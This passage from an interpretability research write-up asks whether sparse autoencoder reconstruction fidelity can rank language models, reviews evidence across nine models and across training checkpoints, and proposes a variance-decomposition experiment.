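| GPT-2 | 768 | 3.96 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 3.95 | 0.159 | 0.149 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 3.19 | 0.108 | 0.227 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 3.11 | 0.089 | 0.208 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 2.88 | 0.080 | 0.217 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 2.51 | 0.115 | 0.330 |
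| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 2.73 | 0.089 | 0.255 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 2.97 | 0.238 | 0.284 |

The rank correlation between clean loss and content FVU is −0.88, so models that predict text better tend to have activations that are harder to reconstruct. Total FVU and delta loss have rank correlations with clean loss of only 0.18 and 0.17.

Activation dimension could explain most of the −0.88 rank correlation between clean loss and content FVU, because every SAE had 64 active latents regardless of dimension. Dimension has a rank correlation of 0.86 with content FVU and −0.89 with clean loss. The partial correlation controlling for dimension is −0.51, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with nine models.

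Three pairs of models match in dimension, and therefore in SAE width and number of active latents. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M are nearly equal on both clean loss and content FVU. Qwen predicts better than Gemma 2 9B and has the higher content FVU, which fits the overall pattern. This result is fragile, because training without PC1 lowers Qwen's content FVU to 0.218, almost the same as Gemma's 0.215. Llama predicts better than Pythia-6.9B but has the lower content FVU, which goes against the pattern.

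The table also gives a rough estimate of compute-equivalent loss. With an SAE spliced in, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 3.20, slightly worse than the intact Pythia-1.4B on the same text. EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on similar amounts of text, so the 1.4B model used about a fifth of the larger model's training compute. By this measure, splicing in the SAE is equivalent to reducing the 6.9B model's training compute by about four-fifths.

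The corresponding loss for Pythia-1.4B is 3.30, between the clean losses of the 160M and 1.4B models. If loss falls smoothly with the logarithm of model size and gradually flattens, Pythia-1.4B keeps roughly 46% to 74% of its compute. The smaller model looks much better preserved, but its SAE had twice as many active latents per dimension. These SAEs were small and had little training, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a good SAE would preserve.

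### Fidelity during training

Comparing checkpoints of a single model is cleaner because the tokenizer, dimension and number of layers stay the same. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) introduces SAE-Track, a method for training a series of SAEs across checkpoints. It mainly studies how features form and drift, and finds, for example, that their directions keep changing after they have a recognisable meaning. Such a series could also show how fidelity changes as the model trains, but if each SAE starts from the previous one, the later SAEs will also have had more training.

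*Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares checkpoints of Pythia-160M by fitting SAEs to its unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final activation into a score for each possible next token. An SAE fitted to the final checkpoint failed to reconstruct early ones. Training a separate SAE for each of the 32 checkpoints fixed this, but those SAEs needed a much higher L0. The results are for weights, so they don't show how activation fidelity changes during training, but they suggest that a study of checkpoints should train a new SAE at each stage and match L0 across stages.

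Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders, which encode two activation vectors together and reconstruct both, on layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B. One crosscoder received activations from step 71,000, about halfway through training, and from the final checkpoint. Another received two identical copies of the activations. Content FVU was 0.356 for the two checkpoints and 0.366 for the identical copies.

Activations from the two stages were therefore about as easy to reconstruct together as two copies of the same activations. This is weak evidence that fidelity changes little in the second half of training. The score combines both checkpoints, so it can't show whether one was easier to reconstruct. It also doesn't cover early training, when a model changes most.

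### The case for a ranking

The best argument for a ranking is that SAE error may scale according to the shape of the activations, which is a property of the subject model. Experiments by Zaher and colleagues on artificial surfaces and on Gemma 2 support this, as does Gao and colleagues' finding that the scaling exponent is worse for larger GPT-4-style models. If exponents or error floors do depend on the activations in this way, researchers could use SAEs to compare models even though no individual SAE is perfect.

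This argument is plausible, but the Gemma analysis wasn't designed to rank models. Zaher and colleagues fitted their regressions separately for each model to avoid mixing up differences in overall level between models with the effect of geometry. That was sensible for their question, but a ranking depends on those differences.

If the geometric account is right, researchers could instead measure intrinsic dimension and curvature directly, which takes much less compute than training dozens of SAEs. Fidelity would then add information only if it predicted differences between models that the geometric measurements missed.

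A better error measure might make fidelity more useful. Zaher and colleagues describe a distance based on how much a model's predictions change, but don't compute it in their experiments. Converting this distance to bits per byte would put scores for different models in the same units, though they would still depend on the SAE.

### The case against

Every fidelity score describes the SAE that researchers found, not the best one that exists. For a given width and L0, let $E^*$ be the lowest error that any SAE could reach on a model's activations. A trained SAE has error

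$$E_{\text{found}} = E^* + \text{slack}, \qquad \text{slack} \ge 0 .$$

The variance explained by a trained autoencoder is therefore only a lower bound on what is possible. If the gap between the two were similar in every model, the ranking of models would mostly stay the same.

But the slack can differ greatly between models. When Delisle and Tan allowed 64 numbers per token both with and without PC1, training without it reduced content FVU by 38% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 2% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. The standard recipe therefore left at least that much room for improvement in Qwen. In the nine-model comparison, training without PC1 moved Qwen from ninth place to sixth.

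It is also unclear whether higher or lower fidelity would indicate a better model. A model that represents more things at once may need more active latents per token, so its error at a fixed L0 would be higher even with the best possible SAE. A simpler model with a badly trained SAE can have the same error. Using content FVU to rank the nine models by quality would put Pythia-70M first, although it is the worst of them at predicting text.

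Karvonen and colleagues warn against trusting small fidelity gains on a single model. Small fidelity differences between models deserve even less trust, because the activations change as well as the SAE.

I find this argument stronger than the argument for a ranking, at least for single scores. It applies less to exponents, because slack that multiplies every error by the same factor doesn't change them. It still applies if SAEs train less well at some widths than at others.

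### An experiment that could decide

The disagreement is partly about sizes, so an experiment should estimate how much of the variation in fidelity comes from the subject model. Researchers would train SAEs on every combination of model and setting, where a setting $c$ is one choice of recipe, depth and L0. The score for model $m$, setting $c$ and seed $s$ is then

$$y_{mcs} = \mu + a_m + b_c + (ab)_{mc} + \varepsilon_{mcs} .$$

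The overall average is $\mu$, and $a_m$ is the model's own contribution. The setting's contribution, $b_c$, raises or lowers every model equally, so it can't change their order. The interaction $(ab)_{mc}$ can, because it measures how much a setting favours one model over another. The rest, $\varepsilon_{mcs}$, is seed noise. The share of the order-relevant variance that comes from the subject model is

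$$S = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{ab}^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2} .$$

In existing data, $S$ depends heavily on which settings the researchers vary. For content FVU in Delisle and Tan's nine models, $S$ is about 84% when the two settings are standard training and training without PC1. When the settings are three depths in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, the estimate of $\sigma_a^2$ is negative, so $S$ is zero by convention. Two models are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the contrast shows that a useful experiment has to vary depth.

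A small version could use six models whose residual streams all have 2,048 dimensions, which would remove the main confounder in the nine-model data.

| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Subject models | Pythia-1.4B, Llama-3.2-1B, the first-generation Gemma 2B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
| SAE recipes | BatchTopK with 16,384 latents, JumpReLU with 65,536 |
| Relative depth | 25%, 50%, 85% |
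| Target L0 | 32, 64, 128 |
| Seeds | 2 for trained models, 1 for untrained controls |

That makes 216 SAEs on trained models and 108 on untrained ones, a little more than SAEBench's collection. The two recipes differ in both architecture and width, which saves training runs. If the models ranked differently under the two recipes, the experiment would show that the ranking was unstable, but not whether architecture or width was responsible.

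Researchers should run all the models on the same documents, cut at the same places. They should then report content FVU, delta loss per byte and KL divergence per byte, each interpolated to the same L0, and repeat the comparison with L0 counted per byte.

The untrained controls could serve as baselines as well as a pass-or-fail test. An untrained copy has the same dimension, tokenizer and layers as the trained model, so subtracting its content FVU from the trained model's would remove much of what those contribute. Ranking models by this difference would come closer to ranking them by what they learned. The untrained copies should keep the scale of the trained weights.

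Before looking at the results, researchers should choose the independent measures and state the direction they expect. Six models give little statistical power, because a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Adding five checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, each with one recipe and one L0 at all three depths, would take 15 more SAEs and test whether fidelity changes with training when the model's design is fixed.

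An $S$ below 50% would be strong evidence against a general ranking, because the choice of setting would then matter more than the choice of model. An $S$ above about 80%, together with a consistent gap between trained and untrained copies, would justify a larger study. Estimating exponents and error floors would require a separate experiment with at least three widths for every model and depth.
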